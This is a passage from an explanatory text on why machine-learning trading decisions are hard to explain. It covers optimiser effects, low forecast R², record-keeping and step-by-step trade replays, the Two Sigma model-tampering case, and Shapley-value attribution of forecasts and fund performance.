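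Even if a fund keeps every version of its model, it may still hold a position after replacing the version that opened it. Suppose February's version forecast 1% and March's forecast only 0.4%. The optimiser's formula now gives a position of $6.25 million, down from $10 million. If the fund kept all its shares because selling them would have cost too much, February's model explains the purchase, but the decision to keep holding depends on March's forecast and an estimate of trading costs.

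An engineer at Knight could find the reused flag by comparing the old code with the new. An engineer who compares the February and March versions of a neural network will probably find that nearly every weight has changed a little. She can run both versions on the same stocks to see where their forecasts differ, but she can't tell from the weights why they differ.

Retraining can also change the trades when the firm has no new information. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026) tests models that rank stocks, using a random number to select 60,000 of roughly 190,000 training examples. Changing only that number moved a model's Sharpe ratio by as much as 4.39 within one 125-day test period, while the average differences between model designs reached only 0.60. The 4.39 difference shows that two models with the same design, trained on different samples of the same data, could trade very differently.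 It doesn't show which model is better, because a Sharpe ratio over half a year is far too noisy.

### Stocks bought because of other stocks

An investigator can understand a forecast completely and still not know why the fund bought the stock. Suppose the fund may also sell short, with the same 2% limit, and the model forecasts −1% for a company that makes valves and exactly zero for the pump maker. Both stocks have a volatility of 8% a month, and their returns have a correlation of 0.6, where 1 means they always move together. With λ still at 50, the optimiser shorts $10 million of the valve maker, the most the limit allows, and buys $6 million of the pump maker as a hedge. If machinery stocks all rise, the fund's gain on the pump maker will offset part of its loss on the valve maker.

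A client who asks which features made the pump maker look attractive is wrongly assuming that it did. The optimiser would have bought about $1.3 million of the stock even with a forecast of −0.3%. The position's own result is also misleading, because it is only half of the trade. If the pump maker falls 15.2% and the valve maker falls 12%, the fund loses about $0.9 million on pumps and makes $1.2 million on valves. Someone who looks only at losing positions would investigate the pump maker and miss that the two positions together made about $0.3 million.

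Without any limits, the optimiser's solution for many stocks is

w = Σ⁻¹μ / λ

where μ is now the list of all the forecasts, w is the list of all the weights, and Σ is a table of how much each stock varies and how closely each pair moves together. Every position is a weighted sum of all the forecasts, so an analyst can divide it exactly among them, just as she can divide a linear model's forecast among its features. Limits spoil this. In the example, any forecast for the valve maker below about −0.41% leads to the same $6 million purchase of pumps.

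The optimiser can also magnify small differences between forecasts. Suppose two pump makers' stocks have a correlation of 0.95 and the fund has no limit on positions. If both forecasts are 1%, each stock gets 1.6% of the fund. If one forecast rises to 1.1%, that stock gets 4.8% and the fund takes a short position in the other worth 1.4% of the fund. Retraining the model could easily change a forecast by that much. *Decision-Focused Learning for Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization via KKT-Based Reformulation* (2026) notes more generally that small forecasting errors may change portfolio weights substantially.

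A person wrote the optimiser, however, and anyone can experiment with it. If an engineer deletes the valve maker and runs the program again, the pump position disappears, which clearly explains why the optimiser chose it. With 500 stocks and dozens of limits, she may have to run many such tests to find the cause of a position.

### Models with no forecast to inspect

Some models produce positions directly. The network in *Deep Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2020) takes in market data and puts out portfolio weights. The training algorithm adjusts the network step by step, in whichever direction raises the portfolio's Sharpe ratio on past data. To keep the weights positive and make them add up to 1, the network gives each stock a score s and converts the scores with a function called softmax:

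wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

*A Universal End-to-End Approach to Portfolio Optimization via Deep Learning* (2021) describes a design that gives each asset a "fitness score" as an intermediate step. A higher score generally means a larger position, but the score doesn't predict anything, so nobody can compare it with what the stock did next. Each position also depends on the other assets' scores. Three stocks with scores of 1 each get a third of the money, but if one score drops to 0, the other two stocks rise to 42% each, even though nothing about them has changed.

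Because the model never produced an expected return, the firm can't give one to a client who asks, however well it kept its files. An investigator also can't tell whether the forecast was bad or the position was too large for a reasonable forecast. She can still replay the decision and divide the weight among the features, as Liang and colleagues did, but they found that the features with the most influence on positions weren't necessarily the ones that helped performance. Some raised returns before trading costs but caused so much trading that they lowered returns after costs.

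Decision-focused learning trains a forecasting model on how well the resulting portfolio performs rather than on how accurate the forecasts are. *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (Lee and Bae, 2024) found that this leads a model to overestimate the returns of stocks that end up in the portfolio and underestimate the rest. The portfolios performed better even though the forecasts were worse. A 1% forecast on file for the pump maker may therefore be a biased estimate of its return. An investigator who takes the number literally might report an error that was an intended result of the training.

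### How little of a return the forecast explains

Suppose none of these problems existed and an engineer could explain every forecast completely. She still couldn't explain much of what happened to any one stock. Researchers measure the accuracy of forecasts with the out-of-sample R², which they compute on data that the algorithm didn't use for fitting:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared returns)

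The best neural network tested by Gu and colleagues reached an R² of about 0.4% when forecasting individual stocks' monthly returns in excess of the risk-free rate. An R² of 100% means perfect forecasts, and zero means the model did no better than forecasting an excess return of zero for every stock every month.

Later estimates are no higher. Barendse and Cheng (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, repeated the exercise with data up to 2021 and some changes to the training. Their neural networks scored between 0.07% and 0.33%, and their linear methods between 0.20% and 0.30%. The simplest network, with one hidden layer, scored highest, and the two deepest scored lowest. Changes in electricity prices are much easier to predict. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) reports an average above 30% for them, and notes that the figure for stock returns is generally below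 1%.

If the forecasts are about the right size on average, the correlation between forecast and outcome is roughly the square root of R². For an R² of 0.4% that is √0.004, or about 0.06. For a stock with a volatility of 8% a month, the part of the return that the forecast doesn't explain has a volatility of

8% × √(1 − 0.004) ≈ 7.98%

Understanding the forecast perfectly would barely reduce someone's uncertainty about next month's returns. If returns follow a bell curve centred on zero, the forecast gets the direction right about 52% of the time.

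Forecasts this weak can still be valuable because a fund makes so many of them. Barendse and Cheng simulated a portfolio that bought roughly the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorted the tenth with the lowest. Their best network gave the portfolio a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 2.2, compared with 0.6 for a portfolio of S&P 500 stocks. The same forecasts would be almost no help in explaining why any particular stock rose or fell. An investigator is therefore more likely to learn something about the model from a thousand positions than from the one that upset the client.

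Noise also makes the other problems worse. If the signal is tiny, very different rules can fit the past about equally well. Having millions of observations helps less than one might expect, because stocks aren't independent of one another. Barendse and Cheng's 2.86 million monthly observations all came from the same 420 months, and the companies' characteristics often moved together. Explanations of performance are noisy as well. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the Sharpe ratio in each year, and about 10% of the estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level. If no feature had mattered, about 5% would have been significant by chance.

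### Which difficulties are peculiar to learned models

Noise and the optimiser make positions hard to explain whether or not a learned model made the forecasts. A linear model with an R² of 0.3% explains just as little of a stock's bad month as a learned model does, and there is no reason to think an analyst's memo explains much more. The optimiser will buy a hedge no matter where the forecasts came from.

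Correlated features, ties between models that perform equally well, and retraining cause problems for any rule that an algorithm fitted to data, including a linear one. Hand-written rules mostly avoid these problems. If the rule is to buy when the price-to-book ratio is below 1, that ratio was the reason for the trade, even if a rule about earnings would have worked equally well. A linear model is an intermediate case, because its coefficients may be arbitrary but an analyst can compare them from one year to the next.

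Interactions that nobody listed are especially a problem with opaque models. Flexible models can also make it harder to tell skill from luck. Barendse and Cheng tested strategies that hold more of the S&P 500 when forecasts are high, and asked how well each would do if it made the best possible use of its features. Once they allowed for errors in the forecasts, the margin of uncertainty grew by 29% to 43% for networks with two or more hidden layers, but shrank for the linear models and the simplest network. Uncertainty falls with the square root of the length of the record, so offsetting the increase for the deeper networks would take a record 1.7 to 2 times as long.

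An opinion piece in Institutional Investor argues that a manager who uses AI cannot give an authentic account of the investment process because "The model built itself", and that investors should judge such strategies by their results instead. But it would take 21 years of results to rule out luck for the pump forecast, and a firm that retrains every year would have used 21 different models by then.

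## Reconstructing the trade from records

An investigator's first job after a loss is to establish what the system did. She can do this without understanding the network's weights, but she needs files that the firm saved at the time, which may be impossible to recreate later.

### What the firm needs to have saved

For the pump maker's purchase, the investigator would want all of these:

| Record | Why she needs it |
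|---|---|
| Raw data, as the firm had it that morning | Suppliers correct their figures later, but the model used the uncorrected ones |
| Features | A bug in the program that computes them can spoil good data |
| Model code and software versions | The same weights can give different forecasts under different code |
| Parameters | Retraining or a stray edit can replace them |
| Random seeds | Without them, nobody can repeat the random choices made in training or forecasting |
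| Forecasts for every stock | A replay needs something to match |
| Optimiser inputs and limits | The position depends on risk and cost estimates, λ, the 2% limit and what the fund already held |
| Orders and fills | They establish what the fund bought, when and at what price |
| Human overrides | Someone may have changed or blocked what the system proposed |

Parameters are the numbers the algorithm fitted, such as a network's weights, and any settings people chose. A seed is the number a computer starts from when it generates a sequence of random-looking numbers, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Most trained networks don't use randomness when they forecast, so a replay usually depends far more on the saved parameters than on the seed.

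The raw data are the easiest item to get wrong, because the firm may believe it has them when it only has a corrected copy. Suppose that on February 3 the supplier's file listed an out-of-date book value of $50 a share for the pump maker, and that the supplier corrected it to $32 in March. At a share price of $40, the price-to-book ratio was 0.8 on the old figure and 1.25 on the new one. An engineer who looks up the company's December accounts in April will get $32, which the model never used. To avoid this, the firm has to store every number with both the date it describes and the date the firm received it. The engineer can then look up the latest figure the firm had received by 7 a.m. on February 3.

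Changes to other companies' data matter too, because firms often measure features relative to the average stock. If the supplier has since deleted companies that went bankrupt, and most of those had been very cheap, the average stock in the file is now less cheap. The pump maker's cheapness score therefore rises, even though its own accounts haven't changed.

A fund that trades once a day can easily store the files needed to reconstruct its trades. A hundred features for each of 3,000 stocks, at 8 bytes per number, take up 2.4 megabytes a day, or about 600 megabytes a year. A network with a million weights takes up about 4 megabytes, so the fund can keep every version it runs. A high-frequency firm needs much more space because its programs may respond to every price change.

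Records of overrides take up little storage but are easily lost. If a portfolio manager phones a trader and tells him to buy only half of what the optimiser proposed, the programs' logs won't contain the reason. The firm should write down who intervened, when, and what the system would otherwise have done. Without a record of what the system would have done, the firm can't tell later whether the manager's interventions made or lost money. Regulators require firms to keep some of these records, but a replay can fail if any of them is missing.

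### A replay, step by step

With the files in hand, an engineer can replay the purchase like this:

1. She traces a fill back to the optimiser's run, the forecast and the version of the model that produced it.
2. She checks that nobody has altered the files since. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing a single digit in the file will almost certainly change the hash. If the firm stored each file's hash on the day, she can compute it again and compare.
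3. She installs the same software on a computer with no connection to the market, so that the replay can't send real orders.
4. She recomputes the features from the stored raw data and compares them with the stored features.
5. She runs the model on the stored features and compares the forecasts.
6. She runs the optimiser on the stored forecasts, holdings and limits, and compares the positions.
7. She compares the position the optimiser wanted with the parent order. If they differ, there should be an override or a block on file that explains why.

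She can't replay the fills, because they depended on what everyone else in the market did that day. She can only compare the firm's record of them with the broker's and the exchange's.

The engineer runs each stage on its stored inputs, not on the output of her previous step, so that she can locate a fault. Suppose she first runs everything from the supplier's current data and gets a forecast of 0.5% for the pump maker instead of the 1% on file. She then runs the model on the stored features and gets exactly 1%, so she has the right model and the difference must come from the features. The stored cheapness score is 1.4 but the recomputed one is 0.4, because the supplier has since corrected the accounts. Although the replay from current data didn't reproduce the trade, it led her to the wrong number that had doubled the forecast.

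The pattern of a mismatch often suggests its cause. If one company's forecast is far off and the rest agree, someone has probably revised that company's data. If every forecast is noticeably off, the engineer probably has the wrong parameters or code. If the forecasts match but the positions don't, she should check the limits, the risk estimates and the previous day's holdings.

A match shows that the engineer's files are enough to produce the trade, with no hidden input or unrecorded phone call. It also gives her a working copy of the decision, so she can change one input at a time and see what happens. Matching 3,000 forecasts to six decimal places is stronger evidence than matching the position, because it is very unlikely to happen by accident. Under the 2% limit, many different forecasts lead to the same $10 million position, so an engineer who loaded the wrong version of the model could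 easily still reproduce the position.

Even a perfect match doesn't show that the data were right or that anyone had approved the model. The match is also reliable only if the files are genuine, and an employee who can edit both the parameters and the log of past forecasts can make them agree. The firm therefore needs copies of both that the people who build and run the models can't alter.

### Why replays fail

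Apart from revised data, the most damaging failure is losing the model's parameters, for example when retraining overwrites them. An engineer can try to train the model again if the training data, code and random seeds survive. Without the seeds she is unlikely to succeed, because a different random selection of training examples can be enough to produce a model that trades very differently. She also needs the old forecasts to check how closely the retrained model matches the lost one.

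Small numerical differences can arise even if every file is intact. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. In the usual format, adding 0.1 and 0.2, then 0.3, gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3, then 0.1, gives 0.6. Graphics chips, which many firms use to run neural networks, split a long sum among many small processors and may combine the partial sums in a different order each time.

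These differences are usually too small to matter, but they can matter when a decision depends on a cut-off. A sensible engineer decides in advance how many decimal places must agree. If a fund buys the 50 stocks with the highest forecasts, and the 50th and 51st differ only in the ninth decimal place, a rounding difference can swap them, and the replay then buys a different stock. Rounding can also change a decision tree's output when a feature lies almost exactly on one of the tree's thresholds.

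Language models hosted by an outside supplier are the hardest to replay, because the fund never has the parameters and the supplier can update or withdraw the model. Language models also normally choose each word at random, using probabilities the network computes, so the same prompt can lead to a purchase on one run and no trade on the next. Turning off the randomness helps, but answers can still vary slightly because the supplier's computers may process a request alongside different requests each time, which can change the order of the arithmetic.

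A fund that uses a supplier's language model has to save what it can't regenerate: the full prompt, every document and price the model retrieved, the supplier's name for the model version, and the complete answer, including any stated reasons (which may not be what drove the decision). If the language model only scores news stories, and the fund's own model uses that score as one input, storing the score is enough to replay the steps that follow.

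If the same version is still available, an engineer can also run the prompt many times to estimate how often the agent makes the same decision, though this doesn't reproduce the run that placed the order. Suppose the agent buys the pump maker in 70 runs out of 100. Allowing for chance, the true probability of buying is between about 61% and 79%, so the purchase was a typical decision for this agent and this prompt. If it buys in only 2 runs out of 100, the fund risked $10 million on a decision the agent rarely makes.

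### Fourteen altered models at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, the New York hedge fund firm whose employee altered settings without permission, trades on forecasts from many models, some of which use machine learning. According to the SEC's January 2025 order against the firm, the machine-learning models' parameters became too large for the secure file that held the models' code, so Two Sigma put them in a database that many employees could edit. Reviewers could therefore approve a model's code while someone else changed the numbers that determined its forecasts.

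Two Sigma staff had recognised weaknesses in some of the firm's models by March 2019, according to the SEC (2025). In January 2022 a senior engineer wrote that it was "dangerous to allow this", according to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*. That June, an employee accidentally overwrote several models' parameters. The firm reversed the changes before the market opened, limited access to certain engineers and required written requests for changes.

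Global Trading reports that between November 2021 and August 2023, a modeller changed the "decorrelation parameters" of fourteen live models, many of which he had built or helped to build. The restrictions of June 2022 didn't stop him, and the firm didn't detect the changes until August 2023.

A firm with many models wants each new one to add something that the others lack, and decorrelation is a way of enforcing this. In a simple version, the firm subtracts part of the existing forecast from the new one:

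contribution of the new model = f_new − c × f_old

where c is the decorrelation parameter. Suppose the existing models forecast 0.3% for the pump maker, the new model also arrives at 0.3%, and the firm adds up the contributions. With c set to 1, the new model contributes nothing and the total stays at 0.3%. If someone sets c to 0, the total becomes 0.6%. The optimiser's formula then doubles the position, from about $4.7 million to $9.4 million, although nobody has learned anything new about the company.

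The altered models caused some of Two Sigma's funds to gain over $400 million and others to lose about $165 million. West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reports that the firm's earlier figures were $450 million and $170 million, and that the gains included funds in which its employees invest. Because the gains were larger than the losses, anyone who checked only the firm's total profits would have found nothing alarming.

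To work out what an altered model cost a client, a firm can replay each day with the approved parameters and compare the resulting portfolio with the real one. This is harder than replaying a single trade because each day's closing holdings affect what the optimiser does the next day. The engineers have to start in November 2021 and run more than 400 trading days in sequence. They also have to assume that the replayed trades wouldn't have changed market prices, so the result is an estimate. It covers only the effect of the changes to the model, so the engineers don't need to explain why any stock rose or fell.

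Two Sigma voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties. The SEC charged that it breached its fiduciary duty to act in its clients' interests when it failed to reasonably address weaknesses it knew about. The settlement also covered a violation of the rule that protects whistleblowers.

In September 2025 the SEC sued the modeller, Jian Wu. According to its *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), he told Two Sigma that his models were producing unique forecasts when his changes had made them effectively copy the forecasts of other models. The SEC alleges in its complaint that he earned millions of dollars in extra pay as a result. It asked the court to make him give up the money, fine him and bar him from working with investment advisers.

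On the same day, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced Wu's indictment for securities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. Its announcement, *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, alleges that Wu's year-end pay reached about $23 million and that he had secretly tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. It also alleges that when the firm discovered the scheme, he changed the parameters again to hide what he had done.

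Wu denied responsibility for the losses long before he was charged. In a December 2023 court filing, he blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval, according to Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says*. Prosecutors called him a fugitive when they announced the indictment. He was still missing two weeks later, when West Side Spirit reported that prosecutors wanted to seize his Manhattan apartment. No court had ruled on the allegations by then.

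The SEC's findings support Wu's complaint about the controls. Weak controls make dishonesty harder to prove, though they don't make the changes honest. If researchers often edited live models and nobody recorded who had agreed to what, investigators need other evidence to tell a fraudulent edit from a routine one. The alleged attempt to hide the earlier changes would be such evidence, if prosecutors can prove it, because someone following common practice would have little reason to hide what he had done.

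### Unexplained models and unrecorded changes

Two Sigma's trouble involved machine learning and trades that the firm hadn't intended, but it wasn't a black box problem, because detecting it didn't require understanding a model. The models' parameters were no longer the ones the firm had approved. A program could have computed the hash of each parameter file every morning, compared it with the hash of the approved version, and blocked trading if they differed. The same check would protect a fund that runs on three hand-written rules, if it keeps the thresholds in a spreadsheet that everyone can edit.

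An ordinary replay might not have caught the changes to the parameters. An engineer who took the parameters from the database would have used the altered ones, as the live system did, and reproduced the trades exactly. She would have found the problem only by also running the approved version. A firm therefore needs a protected copy of the approved version as well as a record of the version that ran.

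Machine learning did contribute indirectly, because the parameters of these models no longer fit in the secure file. Size also makes a changed parameter harder for a person to spot. An analyst who knows a ten-factor formula well might notice an odd coefficient, but nobody would notice one among a million weights. A program can compare a million numbers as reliably as ten, so the firm can still trace such a change by automating the check.

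Locked files and hashes don't explain how a model reached its forecast. A fund could save every item in the table, prove that nobody had changed the parameters, and reproduce the pump maker's forecast to ten decimal places. It still couldn't tell its client, from the replay alone, how much of the 1% came from the stock's low valuation and how much from its poor return last year.

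## Dividing a gain or loss among the model's inputs

A replay gives an engineer a working copy of the model, which she can use to divide a forecast among the model's features, even if the model is a neural network that nobody can summarise. With more work, she can also divide the fund's profits and losses among them.

### The Shapley value

The network forecast 4% for the shipping company, which was cheap and had momentum. It would have forecast 1% if the stock had only been cheap, and zero otherwise, so momentum's share depended on which feature the engineer added first. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the same problem for a group of people who earn more together than separately and have to divide the money. He averaged what each person adds over all the orders in which they could have joined:

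| Order | Cheapness adds | Momentum adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapness first | 1 | 3 |
| Momentum first | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Cheapness therefore gets 2.5 points of the 4% forecast and momentum gets 1.5. With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in the set, and f(S) is the forecast when the model has only those features. The second bracket is what i adds to that forecast. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, each fraction is ½. With three, the fraction is ⅓ when S is empty, ⅙ when S contains one of the other two features, and ⅓ when it contains both.

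Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used this formula to build SHAP, a general method for explaining machine-learning models. They argue that, among all methods that explain a forecast as a starting value plus a share for each feature, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. Local accuracy means that the starting value and the shares add up to the forecast. Missingness means that an absent feature gets a share of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the others, its share doesn't fall. The argument relies on a 1985 result from game theory. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis, reformulates some of Lundberg and Lee's definitions to prove their theorems formally.

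An earlier shortcut for decision trees lacks consistency. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the example of a tree that scores a patient's risk of a disease. The score is 80 for a patient with both a fever and a cough and zero for everyone else, and the average is 20. The shortcut follows a patient's path through the tree and credits the symptom checked at each step with the change in the average score. For a patient with both symptoms, if the tree checks for fever first, the average rises from 20 to 40 and then to 80, so fever gets 20 points and the cough gets 40. Now suppose that a cough adds an extra 10 to any patient's score and the tree checks for it first. The shortcut gives the cough only 25 points, down from 40, although the cough now matters more. Its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

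The researchers also showed the original tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point increase in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values, but one question to 34 people is weak evidence that Shapley values are intuitive in general.

A client may also have good reason to prefer one order over the average. If the fund screens for cheap stocks and then ranks them by momentum, she could reasonably want the credit divided in that order, with 1 point for cheapness and 3 for momentum. An engineer can avoid choosing how to divide the shared credit by reporting the interaction separately, and Lundberg and colleagues define a version of Shapley values that does this for pairs of features. For the shipping company, cheapness alone contributes 1 point, momentum alone contributes nothing, and the combination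 adds another 3. This is more informative than the averaged split of 2.5 and 1.5, but a model with many features has too many pairs to list.

### What it means to leave a feature out

A network can't make a forecast if the stock's momentum is left blank, so the engineer has to enter some number. In the example she used the value for an average stock, so the shares assigned to the inputs explain why this company's forecast was 4 points higher than an average stock's. If the client wants to know why the fund preferred the company to other cheap stocks, the engineer should start from a cheap stock with no momentum, for which the forecast is 1%. Substituting the company's own cheapness doesn't change that forecast, and substituting its momentum adds 3 points, so momentum now gets all the credit. Both answers are correct for the same model and stock.

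SHAP normally starts from the model's average forecast over many stocks. When only some of a stock's features are known, Lundberg and Lee define the forecast as the model's average forecast over stocks that share those features. These averages are hard to compute, so programs often fill in the missing features with values from stocks in general, as if the features were unrelated.

Treating the features as unrelated changes the answer when two of them are nearly copies of each other. Suppose a model uses only a stock's price relative to the company's assets, and that price relative to earnings almost always agrees with it. Under the original definition, the two measures share the credit equally because knowing the second reveals the first, even though the model doesn't use the second. A program that treats the features as unrelated gives the unused measure no credit. This is usually the more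 useful answer for tracing a trade, because it describes what the model used. However, the program may have to run the model on combinations of features that no real company has.

### From points of forecast to dollars

Suppose the fund put 2% of its $500 million into the shipping company and the price then fell 10%. The fund lost $1 million, or 0.20% of its assets. If the fund sizes positions in proportion to its forecasts, it can divide the loss in the same proportions as the forecast. Cheapness then accounts for $625,000 of the loss (0.125% of the fund's assets) and momentum for $375,000 (0.075%).

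These numbers show how much each input contributed to the position, but they don't explain why the price fell. If the price had risen 10%, the fund would have divided a $1 million gain in the same proportions, because the split depends only on how the fund came to hold the shares. The price may have fallen because the company lost a ship or a major customer. Cheap stocks as a group may even have done well that month.

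A feature can also have a negative share of a loss. High debt lowered the pump maker's forecast by 0.2 points, to 1%. With proportional sizing, the position would have been a fifth larger without that feature. The feature's share of the loss is therefore about -$305,000, which counts as a saving even if the shares fell because the company couldn't repay its debts.

However, the fund in the earlier examples doesn't size positions in proportion to forecasts. For a stock as volatile as the pump maker's, any forecast above 0.64% leads to a full 2% position. The shipping company's cheapness alone would have produced a forecast of 1%, enough for the full position, while momentum alone would have led to no position. An engineer who divides the position instead of the forecast attributes the entire $1 million loss to cheapness, even though momentum accounts for 1.5 points of the forecast. To divide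 a loss properly, she has to run the optimiser as well as the model for each combination of features.

### Faster calculations for trees and networks

The formula requires a forecast for every combination of features. Two features have four combinations, but 20 have about a million and 100 have about 10³⁰, far more than any computer could run. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every model. A program can approximate them by averaging over a random sample of orders of the features. It can also use the structure of a particular kind of model.

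Boosted trees allow an exact shortcut. The Shapley values for a sum of trees are the sums of each tree's Shapley values, so a program can deal with each tree separately. When it reaches a question about a feature it is leaving out, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went that way. If 60% of the stocks in the training data had low debt, the low-debt branch gets a weight of 0.6. Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm, Tree SHAP, does this for all combinations of features at once by tracking what proportion of the combinations of each size reaches each end point of the tree. The work grows with the number of end points and the square of the tree's depth, instead of doubling with every extra feature. They report explaining a forecast from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. At that rate, a fund could divide the forecasts for 3,000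 stocks in about four minutes.

Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP, which works for any kind of model and replaces the averaging with a regression. The program runs the model on various combinations of features and fits a simple sum to the results, with one share per feature. The sum must match the model's result exactly when all the features are absent and when all are present. For the shipping company, the two shares must therefore add up to 4. The runs with one feature gave 1 for cheapness and 0 for momentum, and the closest shares that add up to 4 are 2.5 and 1.5. Lundberg and Lee show that, with suitable weights on the different combinations, this regression always gives the Shapley values. In practice the program runs only a sample of the combinations, so it estimates those values.

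They also proposed a faster approximation for neural networks, called Deep SHAP. It builds on an earlier method, DeepLIFT, which compares a network's calculations for one stock with those for a reference, such as the average stock, and passes the difference in the forecast back through the layers. Suppose one unit of the network adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. For an average stock the total is −1, so the unit passes on zero. The shipping company's cheapness adds 3 to the total and its momentum adds 1, so the unit passes on 3 instead. Cheapness supplied three quarters of the increase in the total, so the method credits it with 2.25 of that 3 and momentum with 0.75.

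The exact Shapley values for this unit are 2.5 and 0.5. Momentum gets the 0.5 because by itself it would only have raised the total from −1 to zero, and the unit's output would have been zero. The approximation treats the output as if it rose in a straight line from the reference to the actual value. The approximate shares still add up to the right amount, so an engineer can't detect this error by checking the sum.

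### Methods that describe the whole model

Some other methods describe how a model behaves in general and can't divide the forecast for one stock. Permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature. An engineer shuffles a feature such as momentum among the stocks in a test set, so that each company has another company's value, and measures how much less accurate the forecasts become. If the R² falls from 0.40% to 0.25%, the model relied on momentum for a good part of its small forecasting ability. Shapley values for a forecast don't measure this, because they would be the same even if every forecast turned out to be wrong. But permutation importance doesn't show whether momentum raised or lowered the forecast for the company the client asked about.

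Software for boosted trees often reports simpler measures, such as how many times the trees split on each feature. This count can fall when a feature starts to matter more, as Lundberg and colleagues show, but permutation importance doesn't have that flaw.

A surrogate is a simple model trained to copy a complicated one's forecasts. Wilson includes such simplified versions among the ways to explain a black box after the fact. A small decision tree, which a person can read, might copy a network's forecasts for 3,000 stocks well enough to account for 90% of the variation in those forecasts. But the remaining 10% may be concentrated in the stocks with the most extreme forecasts, which a fund is most likely to buy.

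LIME, another widely used method, can explain a single forecast by fitting a surrogate to the model's behaviour near one stock. Unlike Kernel SHAP, it doesn't force the surrogate to match the model's forecast for that stock. If an engineer fits a simple sum to the four shipping forecasts and gives them equal weight, she again gets 2.5 for cheapness and 1.5 for momentum, but the sum starts from −0.75 instead of zero. The surrogate therefore forecasts 3.25% where the network forecast 4%. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's users choose the weights by rule of thumb, so the shares can lack local accuracy or consistency.

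Li, Turkington and Yazdani designed the "model fingerprint" to summarise how an investment model uses its features. The engineer sets one feature to the same value for every stock, averages the forecasts, and repeats this for other values to get a curve. The slope of the straight line that best fits the curve gives the feature's linear effect, and the curve's departures from that line give its non-linear effect. She then varies two features together to find how much the pair adds beyond the two separate curves. If most of a network's fingerprint is linear, the firm may be able to describe the network to a client much as it would describe a factor model. That description would be misleading if the interaction effect were large. But the fingerprint is an average over many stocks, so the engineer can't use it to establish how much of the shipping company's forecast depended on an interaction.

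### Switching off parts of a fund

An engineer can apply Shapley's formula to anything that a computer can recalculate with some parts missing, including a fund's return. In *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021) divide a fund's performance among the parts of its investment process, such as a set of forecasts, a limit on borrowing, or a restriction on which stocks the fund may hold. They run a backtest, a simulation of how the fund would have traded in the past, for every combination of parts and average what each part adds. In one of their illustrations, a fund earns 8% in a year. The forecasts add 5 percentage points, the borrowing limit adds 1, and an ethical restriction subtracts 1. The fund would have earned the remaining 3 without any of these parts.

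This also offers a way to settle the argument over interaction in Brinson attribution. In the earlier technology and utilities example, allocation subtracted 0.6 points, selection 1.0 and interaction 0.4. If allocation and selection are treated as two parts that can each be on or off, each receives half the interaction, so allocation subtracts 0.8 points and selection 1.2. Moehle and colleagues argue that adding all the interaction to selection is unfair because it favours one order of decisions, though a firm that does choose sectors first might disagree.

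Simpler methods can give very inaccurate results when parts of a fund interact strongly. Moehle and colleagues simulated a fund that tried to beat the S&P 500, using data from 2002 to 2019. The fund had seven parts: five sets of forecasts, a rule that took taxes into account, and a limit on how far the fund could stray from the index. Its predicted risk relative to the index was 2.0% with all seven parts switched on and 0.1% with all of them off.

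They first switched on one part at a time. Each set of forecasts by itself produced a very risky portfolio, while the limit appeared to do nothing because the portfolio was already close to the index without any forecasts. The contributions added up to a risk of 14.7%, more than seven times the actual 2.0%. They then switched off one part at a time. Removing one set of forecasts barely changed the risk, because the other four still pushed the portfolio up to the limit. These contributions added up to −1.0%, which is impossible for a measure of risk. Shapley values add up to exactly 2.0% because they average over all the cases in between.

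The results depend on the simulator, which can only estimate what the fund would have done and earned without some of its parts. Testing every combination of seven parts takes 128 backtests, but 30 parts would take about a billion. Moehle and colleagues recommend drawing combinations at random when there are more than about ten parts, and storing each result to avoid running the same backtest twice.

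### From a feature to a Sharpe ratio

The learned models that Liang and colleagues studied have 18 features, which would require 262,144 backtests, so the researchers estimate each feature's contribution with calculus instead. They multiply each stock's distance from the average on a feature by a number that is normally 1. Setting the multiplier to 0 makes every stock look average on that feature, and setting it to 2 doubles each stock's distance from the average. The feature's contribution is how fast the result changes as the multiplier moves away from 1 while the model stays the same.

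The calculation follows each feature through the stages that turn a model's output into performance. SHAP provides the feature's contribution to each position. Changes in positions determine its contribution to turnover, the amount of trading. Its contribution to the day's return is then

(contribution to each position × that stock's return, added up over all stocks) − c × (contribution to turnover)

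where c is the cost of trading. Suppose a feature adds 5% of the portfolio to one stock, which rises 0.2%, and subtracts 5% from another, which falls 0.1%. The feature has earned 0.015% before costs. If it caused the fund to open both positions that day, it added 10 percentage points to turnover. At the study's cost of 5 basis points (0.05%) per unit of turnover, that costs 0.005%, so the feature has contributed 0.010%.

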